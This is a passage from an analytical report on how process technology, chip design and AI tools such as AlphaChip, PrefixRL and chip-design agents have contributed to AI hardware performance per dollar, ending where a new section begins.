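Chips for mining Bitcoin became 510 times faster per square millimetre in a few years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and design for the remaining factor of 1.7. GPUs became 13 to 16 times faster at drawing game graphics over five process generations, but design contributed a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. For the best video-decoding chips, the factor from design fell below 1. One of these chips had about 36 times as many transistors as the earliest design, and its designers had not found equally good uses for all of them.

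The study also found that the first GPU architecture on a new process usually gets less out of its transistors than the last one on the old process. Designers then make up the difference. Some design work therefore only offsets this loss, so it doesn't register as a gain in this measure even though the chip would be worse without it.

AI was an exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that the specialisation return rose by up to six times within about four years for reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) running two image-recognition networks. They expected the return to level off as the field matured, as it had for graphics and video. They projected that such chips would be only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster than the best of 2018 at 5 nanometres, the last process they foresaw.

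Nvidia's peak speed has since risen 160-fold, from the V100's 125 trillion operations per second to the B200's 20,000 trillion. This doesn't refute the projection, which covered particular networks on another type of chip, but it points to a difference between AI and Bitcoin mining. Every Bitcoin miner has to compute the same function, so designers can only look for better ways to compute it, whereas AI developers can change the computation itself. For example, they can train models that work with 4-bit numbers, which lets chip designers build simpler circuits.

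Dally and the accelerator-wall study also count transistors differently. Dally credits the process with a factor of 2.5 between 28 and 5 nanometres, but density alone rose more than fivefold over just the 16-to-5-nanometre part of that range, according to *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM. Dally's figure is probably lower because he seems to count only the process gain that a chip can use within its power limit. In Fuchs and Wentzlaff's model, a large 5-nanometre chip could do about 1,000 times as much work as a small 45-nanometre one, but an 800-watt limit cuts this to about 300. Dally credits the extra arithmetic units entirely to design, although designers needed the denser transistors to fit them in.

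*Defying Moore* separates the two causes in another way, by asking how much faster a chip would run real AI models if only its process changed. Its model divides running time into work limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays. A move from 12 to 3 nanometres speeds up arithmetic 14.5-fold but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged, because the bandwidth comes from separate memory chips. For a workload like a language model, with 64% of the time in arithmetic, 26% in memory and 10% in delays, the speed-up is

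1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

From 7 to 3 nanometres it is only 1.45. The article then simulates a specialised 12-nanometre design called Galileo. Across a standard set of AI tasks, Galileo ran trained models 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 and 1.4 times as fast as the 5-nanometre H100.

Galileo exists only in simulation, so this is weaker evidence for the power of design than a result from a real chip would be. Comparing it with measured results for products with mature software probably flatters it. The version that beat the A100 had almost exactly the same peak speed and won by keeping its arithmetic units busier, which doesn't increase peak FLOP per dollar.

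### The cost of a transistor

Smaller transistors used to make computation cheaper by making each transistor cheaper. Whether they still do is disputed. *Defying Moore* gives these estimates, relative to 12 nanometres:

| Process | Wafer price | Area of the same circuit | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
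| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

By these estimates, the cost halved between 12 and 5 nanometres and then stopped falling. But the columns are not fully consistent, because multiplying wafer price by area gives 0.37 at 3 nanometres instead of 0.50, which would mean that costs were still falling.

Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports a more pessimistic estimate from Milind Shah of Google, who found that the cost of 100 million logic gates has not fallen since TSMC began mass production at 28 nanometres in 2012. The two estimates disagree about 7 and 5 nanometres but agree that the newest processes bring little or no saving. Reported wafer prices at 2 nanometres also suggest this. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites one report that a 2-nanometre wafer costs about $30,000, which is 10% to 20% more than a 3-nanometre one, and another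 that it costs over 50% more. TSMC would have to fit proportionally more transistors on each wafer to keep the cost per transistor level.

Cheaper transistors only slightly reduce the cost of an AI accelerator. Logic dies make up less than 15% of the B200's production cost, according to Epoch AI, so halving the cost of every transistor would lower the total by about 7% at most. Density still matters because lithography machines limit the size of a die. Denser transistors let the same package do more arithmetic, which spreads the cost of its memory and assembly over more operations.

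### From the P100 to the GB300

Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100, released nine years earlier in 2016, according to Epoch AI. It costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar.

The GB300 has two large dies where the P100 had one, which accounts for a factor of 2. The figures in *Defying Moore* imply that transistors became 5.3 times denser between the P100's 16-nanometre process and the GB300's, which belongs to the 5-nanometre generation. They also became up to 2.5 times faster, though power limits kept designers from using all of that speed. Design accounts for the rest of the gain.

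| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Second die | 2 |
| Denser transistors | 5.3 |
| Faster transistors | 1 to 2.5 |
| Design (remainder) | 19 to 8 |
| Performance | about 200 |
| Higher price | divide by 5.5 |
| Performance per dollar | about 37 |

Design therefore supplied 39% to 56% of the log growth in performance, so assuming one half looks reasonable. The table somewhat overstates design's share because the P100's die was smaller than either of the GB300's two dies.

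Two other choices raise design's share. The first is to count operations instead of bit-operations. The 200-fold gain is in bit-operations, which leave out part of the benefit of moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. Counted as operations in the shortest floating-point format each chip supports, speed rose about 800-fold and speed per dollar about 150-fold. Design, including number formats, then supplied 51% to 65% of the growth in speed. The second choice is to set the higher price against the extra transistors. A GB300 has at least ten times as many transistors as a P100 but costs 5.5 times as much, so each dollar bought only about twice as many. Most of the 37-fold gain per dollar then came from getting more work out of each transistor.

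But the price also includes profit, so FLOP per dollar can change without any change in chip design or manufacturing process. Suppose Nvidia kept 60% of the P100's price as profit and 80% of the GB300's. The price would have gone from 2.5 times the production cost to 5 times, and performance per dollar of production cost would have risen about 73-fold, twice the gain that buyers saw.

Much of the fast growth in FLOP per dollar after mid-2024 came from putting more silicon into each package without raising the price in proportion. Based on Epoch AI's estimated price ranges, the GB300 has nearly four times the H100's performance at about 1.7 times its price. Process technology contributed little, since Dally's factor for it rises only from 2.5 to 3 between the H100 and the B200. The second die contributed a factor of 2. Logic is a small part of the cost, as the B200's two dies together cost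 Nvidia less than $1,000, plus about $1,100 for advanced packaging.

### Why Google's TPU scores higher

Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 in Epoch AI's series and the GB300 scores 2.33, so the TPU appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar. Both chips are specialised for AI and TSMC makes both, so Google's design might be much better.

Most of the difference comes from accounting. Epoch AI prices the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia, around $43,000, but prices the TPU at what Google pays. Google's cost includes the profit of Broadcom, which turns Google's architecture into a physical layout and orders the chips from TSMC.

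The GB300 would match the TPU's score if Nvidia sold it for about $17,000. It probably costs around $7,900 to produce, based on the B200's $6,400 and about 100 extra gigabytes of memory at $15 each, so Nvidia would still keep 54% of the revenue at that price. If Epoch AI valued both chips at production cost, the TPU would score higher only if Broadcom had kept more than about 54% of what Google paid. The scores therefore show how much cheaper computation becomes for a company that can design its own chips and avoid Nvidia's profit, but they provide little evidence that Google's engineers got more computation per dollar of manufacturing.

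Google now sells its newer TPU v7 to other companies, which allows a fairer comparison. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) measured the cost of running the open model Qwen3.5 in 8-bit arithmetic, including the cost of owning the whole system, not just the chip. At 100 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on the B300. The TPU was thus 19% to 34% cheaper for an outside buyer, a much smaller lead than a factor of 2.5.

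The gap depends on the workload and on who is paying. At 20 tokens per second per user, the TPU delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 at an outside customer's costs and 77% more at Google's own. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports Google's similar claim that a TPU v7 costs it 44% less to own than a GB200 server. Nvidia's chips still lead in 4-bit arithmetic, which the TPU v7 doesn't support. Nvidia's GB300 in a 72-GPU rack also delivered about 30% more tokens per dollar than the TPU at medium response times, but it used a software optimisation that outside TPU users did not yet have.

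### Why the shares are hard to extrapolate

Design gains and process gains multiply, so there is no unique way to divide the total between them. If better design makes a chip 10 times faster and a better process makes it 5 times faster, the total gain is 50 times. Without the design work, the chip would be only 5 times faster, so design seems responsible for 90% of the final speed. Without the new process, it would be only 10 times faster, so the process seems responsible for 80%. Shares based on logarithms add up to 100%, with 59% for design and 41% for the process, but using logarithms is a convention.

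Even log shares treat process technology and design as independent causes, and often they aren't. When Fuchs and Wentzlaff simulated accelerators for 16 kinds of computation, the largest source of speed was splitting the work among more parallel units. That is a design decision, but it needs more transistors. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, concludes that parallelism can't keep driving progress by itself. If process technology stopped improving, design could therefore contribute less growth than these tables credit to it. Gains from process technology also depend on design, since new transistors are worth little until designers find a use for them.

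Many of the largest design gains can also happen only once. Matrix instructions cut the energy overhead of each calculation from 2,000% to about 22% of the useful energy, and removing the rest would make the calculation at most 1.2 times as efficient. Number formats have gone from 32 bits to 4 and have little room left to shrink. Bitcoin mining went through the same sequence faster. Purpose-built mining chips came to do about 600,000 times as much work per square millimetre as an ordinary processor. Most of the gain from design came with the switch to such chips, and later designs got only about twice as much out of the same transistors.

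The steady growth rate of the past thus came from a series of separate inventions, each of which yielded gains for only a few generations. AI tools could keep up that rate only by finding new inventions of similar size. The historical split also leaves out how much research each invention took, so a forecaster can't use design's share of past growth to estimate r, the returns to hardware research, for design alone.

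## Experiments with machine-learned circuit layout

Past chips show how much design has contributed to FLOP per dollar, but not whether AI tools can find improvements that engineers and existing software would miss. A controlled experiment can test this by giving an AI tool and competing methods the same circuit and comparing the results. Two tools have detailed published results. Google's AlphaChip arranges the large components of a circuit, and Nvidia's PrefixRL designs adders. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries and scores many solutions and gradually learns to make choices that score well.

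### Placement as an optimisation problem

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and compute cores. On a TPU, a block contains up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Macros are large ready-made components such as memory arrays, and standard cells are small logic gates. A list called the netlist records which components the wires must connect. Macro placement means positioning the macros so that they don't overlap and the cells and wires will fit well around them.

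Placement comes before the wires exist, so software has to estimate their length. The usual estimate for one connection is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around all the points it joins:

estimated length = (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

A connection between points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) has an estimated length of 3 + 4 = 7. Adding these estimates gives the estimated total wire length for the whole block. Shorter wires generally use less power and deliver signals sooner. But the layout with the least wire may crowd too many wires into one area or delay one critical signal, so designers can't rely on total length alone.

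Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best layout of a large block. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021), the *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaChip, calculates that 1,000 items can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 squares in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways. Engineers therefore settle for good approximations. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, starts with any layout and repeatedly moves or swaps components. It keeps changes that improve the layout and some that worsen it, because a layout sometimes has to get worse before it can get better. Analytical placers, which are faster on large circuits, replace the wire estimate with a smooth function and move all the components at once. Google's engineers still spent months adjusting the macros by hand, and EDA tools took up to 72 hours to evaluate each attempt.

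### How AlphaChip places a block

AlphaChip first groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid averaging about 30 rows and 30 columns. It then represents the netlist as a graph, with macros and clusters as nodes and their connections as edges. A neural network computes a set of numbers for every node and edge, then repeatedly updates each edge's numbers using those of the two nodes it joins, and each node's numbers using the average of those for its edges. After several rounds, the numbers for a macro also reflect the components around it in the circuit.

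The program places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. For each macro, the network assigns a probability to every grid square, excluding squares where components would be packed too tightly, and the program draws a square at random from these probabilities. Once all the macros have positions, a simpler method positions the clusters by treating the wires as springs. Only then does the program calculate a score:

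reward = −(wire length) − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Congestion measures how full the wiring space is in the most crowded tenth of the grid squares, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. If a layout scores well, training makes the choices that produced it more likely in the next attempt.

This score is a proxy for what designers want. Reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of examples, and a commercial EDA tool is far too slow to evaluate that many layouts, so AlphaChip never calculates power or timing while it learns. Once the macro layout is finished, a commercial tool places the individual cells around it and measures the result.

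Google also trains the network on other blocks before giving it a new one. For the Nature paper, this pre-training used 20 TPU blocks and took 48 hours on 20 GPUs. AlphaChip then spent up to six hours on each new block, using 16 GPUs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, a public processor core, a version without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version could do in six.

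### Google's results

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks that were not in its training data. They compared its layouts with those Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU. The table shows AlphaChip's result relative to the human layout, so a negative number is an improvement.

| TPU block | Area | Power | Wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1% | −4.0% | +0.3% |
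| 2 | −16.3% | −12.1% | −6.1% |
| 3 | −0.2% | −2.8% | +0.3% |
| 4 | −0.5% | +1.8% | −2.3% |
| 5 | −0.6% | +1.5% | −3.7% |
| All five together | −2.6% | −3.8% | −2.8% |
| All except block 2 | −0.3% | −0.9% | −1.3% |

Block 2 accounts for most of the savings. On the other four blocks, AlphaChip roughly matched the engineers but took hours instead of months. The paper also compared AlphaChip with RePlAce, an analytical placer from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). RePlAce used 3% less wire than AlphaChip in total, but three of its five layouts were unusable because signals arrived too late or the wires were too crowded.

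Google has since used AlphaChip in its products. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e (taped out in August 2020), 15 in the v5p (a year later) and 25 in Trillium, or v6e (October 2022). Based on Google's charts, The Decoder reports that the layouts used 3.2% less wire than human ones in the v5e and 6.2% less in Trillium. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips.

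Production use is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are at least acceptable. As Goldie and colleagues point out, Google has far more money at stake in its TPUs than in the reputation of a research paper, and the TPU team took a long time to trust the tool. But production use doesn't show whether another program would have done as well. The best evidence on that is a blind test Google ran in May 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with ties on the rest. Google hasn't published the data, and Goldie and colleagues say that software licences forbid public comparisons.

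### The dispute over AlphaChip

In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), Igor Markov argues that the Nature paper compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. The Nature paper tested RePlAce on clusters of cells, although RePlAce works best on individual cells. It didn't report final chip measurements for simulated annealing, and it said little about the engineers who made the human layouts. The six-hour figure excludes pre-training. Outsiders can't check the main results because Google has kept the five TPU blocks secret.

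Markov also doubts that AlphaChip could have caused some of the reported gains. AlphaChip's score includes no timing analysis, and the sizes of the chip and its macros don't change during placement. Goldie and colleagues confirm that AlphaChip treats area as a fixed constraint, so the 16% area saving on block 2 probably has some other cause.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at UCSD provided the first outside test. They rebuilt the missing parts of Google's published code and ran it on public circuits, where both simulated annealing and a commercial placer outperformed it. Goldie and colleagues reply that the UCSD team tested a crippled version of the method:

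- The team did no pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compare to testing the Go program AlphaGo before it had ever seen a game.
- It used 26 processes to generate practice layouts, where Google had used 512, and 8 GPUs where Google had used 16.
- It stopped training on some circuits while the results were still improving.
- Its circuits used 45- and 12-nanometre processes. Google's blocks used processes below 7 nanometres, on which wires become congested at lower densities.

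These objections were reasonable because pre-training is central to Google's method. Markov also alleges research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. They say that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he reviewed two critical studies without disclosing that he had co-written one of them. Kahng also has an interest, because he helped write RePlAce. Nature investigated the paper, let it stand and published an addendum in September 2024. Google and DeepMind didn't provide any benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them.

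### The retest with pre-training

The UCSD team then repeated its study to answer the objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, tests the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024. The team used 256 processes to generate practice layouts, trained for twice as long as recommended and added 7-nanometre circuits. The team also improved its version of simulated annealing, which now runs 80 searches in parallel and periodically replaces the worst layouts with copies of the best eight.

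The main comparison covers three public designs, each on three manufacturing processes. Annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases. Total timing violation, the sum of the delays by which signals miss their deadlines, was smaller for AlphaChip in five cases according to the paper's results table and six according to its text. The next table shows one of the larger circuits, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, on a 45-nanometre process. To compare computing resources, Cheng and colleagues count one GPU as ten CPUs.

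| Method | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total timing violation (nanoseconds) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | – |

Cadence's placer, on sale since 2019, used less wire than AlphaChip in all nine cases. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases involving the two larger designs. Pre-training helped less than Google had reported. On Ariane, the pre-trained network took about as long to reach a good layout as one trained from scratch. On an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, the pre-trained network succeeded where training from scratch failed, but annealing used 12% less wire and took 10 hours instead of 189.

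The retest also ran AlphaChip without pre-training nine times on the same circuit. The total timing violation ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds across these runs, while power varied by less than 1%. The Nature paper reports one timing result per method for each of its five blocks, so its timing gains could easily be due to chance.

Cheng and colleagues dealt with most of the technical objections, but they couldn't test TPU blocks. They also left out a newer method that Google now recommends for positioning cell clusters, because they wanted to evaluate the original paper. Google pre-trained its network on TPU blocks, so it may work better on other TPU blocks than on public processor cores. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song et al., 2025), a survey of the field, lists poor transfer to new circuits as the main weakness of reinforcement-learning placers. If that is right, AlphaChip could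 have beaten commercial tools inside Google in 2020 and still lose to them on public circuits. The public evidence supports a modest improvement over Google's engineers, but not a general advantage over the best conventional software.

The scores that AlphaChip and other AI placers learn from often fail to match the quality of the final layout. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts by score and by final measurements. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the agreement between the rankings was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.05 for the worst timing violation. Goldie and colleagues had answered a similar finding in the first study by noting that machine learning often succeeds with targets only loosely related to the goal, as when language models learn by predicting the next word. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*,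 a separate 2025 study that tested six AI placers on 20 circuits, also found that intermediate scores often fail to match the final power, performance and area. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) suggests learning the score from layouts by human experts, since wire length misses much of what experts consider.

### Adders designed by PrefixRL

PrefixRL avoids this problem because its reward uses the quantities that designers care about. To add two binary numbers, a circuit must compute the carry into each position, which depends on all the lower positions. Computing many carries in parallel is faster than computing them one after another, but it needs more gates and so takes more space. A huge number of arrangements, called prefix graphs, lie between these extremes, and the designer wants the smallest circuit for each acceptable delay.

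In NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the program adds or removes one node of the graph at each step, and the software repairs the graph if it would no longer add numbers correctly. A conventional synthesis tool then turns the graph into gates and optimises them, and the program's reward is the resulting improvement in area and delay. NVIDIA trained several versions that weigh area and delay differently, which produced designs for a range of speeds.

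The best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than the one from a leading EDA tool at the same delay. Against earlier designs, *PrefixRL* (2022) reports reductions in size of up to 16% for 32-bit adders and 30% for 64-bit adders. The reductions are smaller at most speeds. The comparison is much cleaner than in the AlphaChip dispute because both adders do the same job equally fast, but the results come from Nvidia itself.

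Synthesising one 64-bit adder during the search takes about 35 seconds, so Nvidia used 256 CPUs to keep each GPU supplied with results. Training for 64-bit adders took more than 32,000 GPU-hours, which implies about 8 million CPU-hours. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote for their own experiments, this would cost roughly $340,000, mostly for CPUs. That is small next to a design budget of $500 million, but a lot for one type of circuit.

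### From one block to the whole chip

A 25% smaller adder makes a chip much less than 25% cheaper, because the saving shrinks at each step:

saving in production cost = saving on the block × block's share of the die × die's share of production cost

Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, contains nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed by AI. Nvidia's example adder measures 31.4 square micrometres, which saves about 10.5 square micrometres if it is 25% smaller than the conventional version. If all 13,000 circuits saved as much, the total would be 0.14 square millimetres, or about 0.016% of a die near the maximum size of 858 square millimetres. If logic makes up 15% of production cost, an upper estimate for the B200, the saving on a $6,400 chip is about 15 cents. Nvidia would have to sell more than two million chips for the saved silicon to cover the training cost, although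 it can also reuse the method on later designs.

Designers could instead fill the free space with more arithmetic units. That would raise performance by up to 0.016%, which equals less than four hours of progress at the recent growth rate. This estimate could be far too low if the other circuits are larger than the example. Under the much more generous assumption that such circuits took up 10% of the die and all shrank by 25%, the chip would have room for 2.5% more logic, a one-time gain equal to about three weeks of progress.

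AlphaChip's savings need a different conversion, because shorter wires don't lower a chip's price by themselves. They can help by reducing power, since many accelerators run at their power limit. In the retest, Cadence's layout of the 12-nanometre version of BlackParrot had 34% less wire than AlphaChip's but used only 5% less power and about 0.5% less cell area. Across the nine cases, each 1% of wire saved came with at most 0.6% less power, and in one case power rose. As a rough estimate, Trillium's 6.2% saving in wire would therefore cut power in the affected blocks by 0 to 3.5%.

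If those 25 blocks used half of the chip's power, the saving for the whole chip would be at most 1.8%. Even if Google could turn all of that into extra speed, FLOP per dollar would rise by only about as much as it normally does in two weeks. The time saved on layout could matter more, because getting a new TPU into service one month earlier would raise FLOP per dollar on any given date by about 3%. Google hasn't published how much earlier any TPU taped out because of AlphaChip, and faster placement makes tape-out earlier only if the rest of the project isn't holding it up.

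Tests on a fixed circuit can't show whether AI would repeat such gains every year, since every circuit has a best possible layout and each improvement leaves less to gain. The closest thing to a trend is that AlphaChip's wire-length advantage over human designers grew from 3.2% on the v5e to 6.2% on Trillium. The two chips had different blocks, but if human layouts stayed equally good, AlphaChip reduced wire length by about 3% over 26 months. Under the same generous assumptions about power, that would add about 0.4% a year to performance and raise annual growth in FLOP per dollar from 49% to roughly 49.6%.

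A tool that produces layouts in hours could matter more if it let architects compare many more designs before choosing one. Mirhoseini and colleagues note that architects couldn't explore many designs in detail when each needed months of layout work. Past gains from matrix instructions and shorter number formats suggest that architectural choices matter far more than shorter wires. None of these tests measured that benefit, because the architecture was fixed before the layout programs started.

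## Benchmarks of AI agents that design and verify chips

AlphaChip and PrefixRL each handle one step of chip design, while language-model agents can work through many steps in a row. An agent is a language model that can use software to edit files and run programs. With chip-design tools, it can choose an architecture, write the RTL and produce a layout.

### How an agent designs a circuit

The agent reads a specification, writes RTL, simulates it on test inputs and fixes the mistakes it finds. Then it runs the synthesis, placement and routing tools, reads their reports on timing, power and area, and revises the RTL or the tool settings. It repeats this until the design meets its targets or the budget runs out.

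*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes one complete run of this loop. The agent received a 219-word description of a small processor core for RISC-V, an open instruction set. It drafted a design and reviewed the draft by tracing instructions through it cycle by cycle. It wrote and tested each module separately before connecting them. To test the whole core, it ran the same programs on its design and on Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator, and treated any difference as a bug.

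In one test, the core wrote a wrong value to the wrong register. The agent converted the recorded signals into a table, wrote a short script to search it, and traced the error to a jump instruction. The core should have discarded the instruction fetched just after the jump, but executed it. Once the test programs passed, the agent used the timing reports to make the core faster, and added a four-stage multiplier that the specification hadn't described.

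After 12 hours, the agent had a layout that reached 1.48 GHz in the tools' timing analysis, below the 1.6 GHz target. On a standard benchmark, the core performs about as well as a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011.

Agents need more precise specifications than a human colleague would. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), which gives practical advice to analog circuit designers, recommends converting all tool results into text and writing every requirement as a pass/fail condition. Agents take conditions literally, so vague requirements lead to rework. Without a clear stopping rule, they may also keep improving a circuit that already meets its specification.

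### From short problems to complete layouts

Early benchmarks covered only the first part of the loop. The second version of Nvidia's VerilogEval benchmark has 156 short problems. Each describes a small circuit in words, and a test program checks the code that the model writes. Agents now solve nearly all of these problems. Nvidia's *Configurable Graph-Based Task Solving with the Marco Multi-AI Agent Framework* reports a success rate of 94.2%, and I-Connect007 reports that an agent from the startup ChipAgents solved 152 of the 156.

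Feedback from tools accounts for part of this success. *NL2GDS* (Eland, Thiyagalingam and colleagues, 2026) compared models on one of the hardest VerilogEval problems, with and without a loop that plans, reviews and corrects the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 4% of the checks without the loop and 84% with it. Sonnet 4.5 passed 99.9% without it, so the loop was almost unnecessary with a better model on that problem.

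Researchers have since moved on to longer tasks. In *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) counted 115 chip-design agents up to August 2026, 89 of them from 2025 or 2026. They argue that many problems occur when one tool passes its results to the next. For example, a placement tool can have the right netlist and still fail because its timing-constraints file is out of date.

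*Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with agents asked to turn the finished RTL of a small processor into a layout using commercial tools. Written expert guidance helped the agents understand individual steps, but they still didn't reliably complete the whole flow. Many physical-design failures came from commands that work only in certain versions or modes of a tool. Agents that made similar progress differed by up to 141-fold in cost efficiency.

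Some agents can take a chip from a written specification to a layout. In *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the system designed a minimal RISC-V processor and extended it in stages to a small system-on-chip with 224,181 cells. The layout passed its final physical checks, and nobody intervened after the start. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, approved the work and suggested major changes such as out-of-order execution, while the agents did the detailed design and testing. These processors use ideas that have been in textbooks for decades, so they provide little evidence that agents can invent anything comparable to matrix instructions.

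### IC-Atlas

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 24 digital and 9 analog tasks. Analog circuits, such as amplifiers, process continuously varying signals. In each task, the agent turns a specification into a physical layout, choosing the architecture, circuit and tool settings. Separate programs then check whether the layout works and obeys the physical rules. They also measure the timing and power of digital layouts and simulate analog layouts with the unwanted electrical effects of their wiring included.

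The agents made 396 runs, or two attempts per agent at each task. The final submission qualified in 25.0% of the digital runs (about 72 of 288) and 35.2% of the analog runs (about 38 of 108). Successful runs improved substantially on the baseline designs through changes to both architecture and layout.

The benchmark also scores how efficiently an agent improves its design. Roughly,

optimisation score = average of the best verified quality so far × share of checkpoints that passed

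where the average runs over the computing work the agent has used. Suppose an agent reaches a quality of 1 after a fifth of its work and keeps it. The average is then 0.8. If half of its saved versions were invalid, its score falls to 0.4. Early improvements therefore count for more, and so does keeping the design valid along the way.

Runs failed for several reasons. Agents overlooked how a choice at one stage would affect a later one. Some found a valid design and then lost it, or lost earlier improvements, as they kept making changes. Others diagnosed a fault correctly but couldn't repair it. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarked agents on 145 tasks on fixing layout errors and meeting PPA targets, also found them weak at balancing several goals at once.

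Losing a valid design seems the easiest of these faults to fix, because ordinary software can save every version that passes and submit the best one. Predicting how an architectural choice will affect wiring and timing is much harder, and human teams also spend months on it.

Repeated attempts could compensate for a low pass rate. Eight independent attempts, each with a 25% chance of success, would give a 90% chance of at least one valid design. Retries would probably help less than this, because failures tend to concentrate on the hardest tasks. They also help only if someone can tell which design is valid. IC-Atlas provides the programs that check this, but a company designing a new chip has to write most of its own tests.

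A benchmark that Nvidia and ChipAgents released in October 2026 produced an even lower score. According to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*, the best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%. ChipAgents sells chip-design agents, so it has some interest in general-purpose models doing badly on the test.

### Designing in a higher-level language

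Engineers can also describe a circuit in C++ and let a compiler turn it into RTL, a method called high-level synthesis. The compiler decides what happens in each clock cycle, so the designer writes less but has less control. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026) from the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether high-level synthesis helps agents.

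Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-sol were given eleven tasks from language models, robotics, information retrieval and matrix arithmetic. The agents had up to five rounds of an hour each, and hidden tests checked their work. All the circuits ran on a model of an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip. The table gives running times in milliseconds for some of the results.

| Task | Model | Direct RTL | C++ | C++, then refined RTL |
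|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in a language model | GPT | 2.54 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Encoding 3D sensor data | GPT | 9.22 | 2.61 | 2.20 |
| Selecting memory pages | GPT | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Removing duplicate boxes in object detection | Gemini | 6.16 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Removing duplicate boxes in object detection | GPT | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

On average, circuits compiled from an agent's C++ ran 2.3 times as fast as those the same agent wrote directly in RTL. When the agent then refined the compiler's RTL, the average rose to 2.6. The 2.6 average covers 13 combinations of task and model on eight of the eleven tasks, and Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. It would fall to 2.3 without the largest result, a 13.8-fold speed-up for Gemini on the box-removal task. GPT's direct RTL was faster on that task than anything either model produced through C++, so the large speed-up mostly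 reflects how slow Gemini's direct RTL was.

The study measured speed within a limit on circuit size, not computation per dollar. In the box-removal task, Gemini's C++ version was 12 times as fast as its direct RTL but used about 22 times as many logic elements, so each element did about 43% less work. A designer who wants to fit as much useful arithmetic as possible on an accelerator might therefore prefer many copies of the slower circuit.

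Other changes did save hardware. In the memory-page task, the compiler's circuit multiplied a number by both a minimum and a maximum and kept the larger product. The number's sign determines which product will be larger, so Gemini's version used the sign to choose between the minimum and maximum before multiplying. This cut the multiplier blocks from 64 to 32 at almost the same speed.

The human expertise built into the compiler also narrowed the gap between models. On six tasks, Gemini's circuits achieved 40% of the speed-up of GPT's when both models wrote RTL directly, and 95% when both wrote C++ for the compiler. Better EDA tools and better models can therefore partly replace each other, so a forecaster who counted both gains in full would overestimate the total.

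The most relevant result for AI accelerators concerns matrix multiplication. Ding and colleagues started from a design by AutoSA, a specialised compiler that already generates good circuits for this task, and the agents made it 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast by raising the clock speed. The same gain in a commercial accelerator, at no extra cost, would equal five to eight months of progress at 49% a year. Expecting the gain to carry over is optimistic, since Nvidia's engineers have already spent years tuning these circuits for the factory's process.

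### Searching for better architectures

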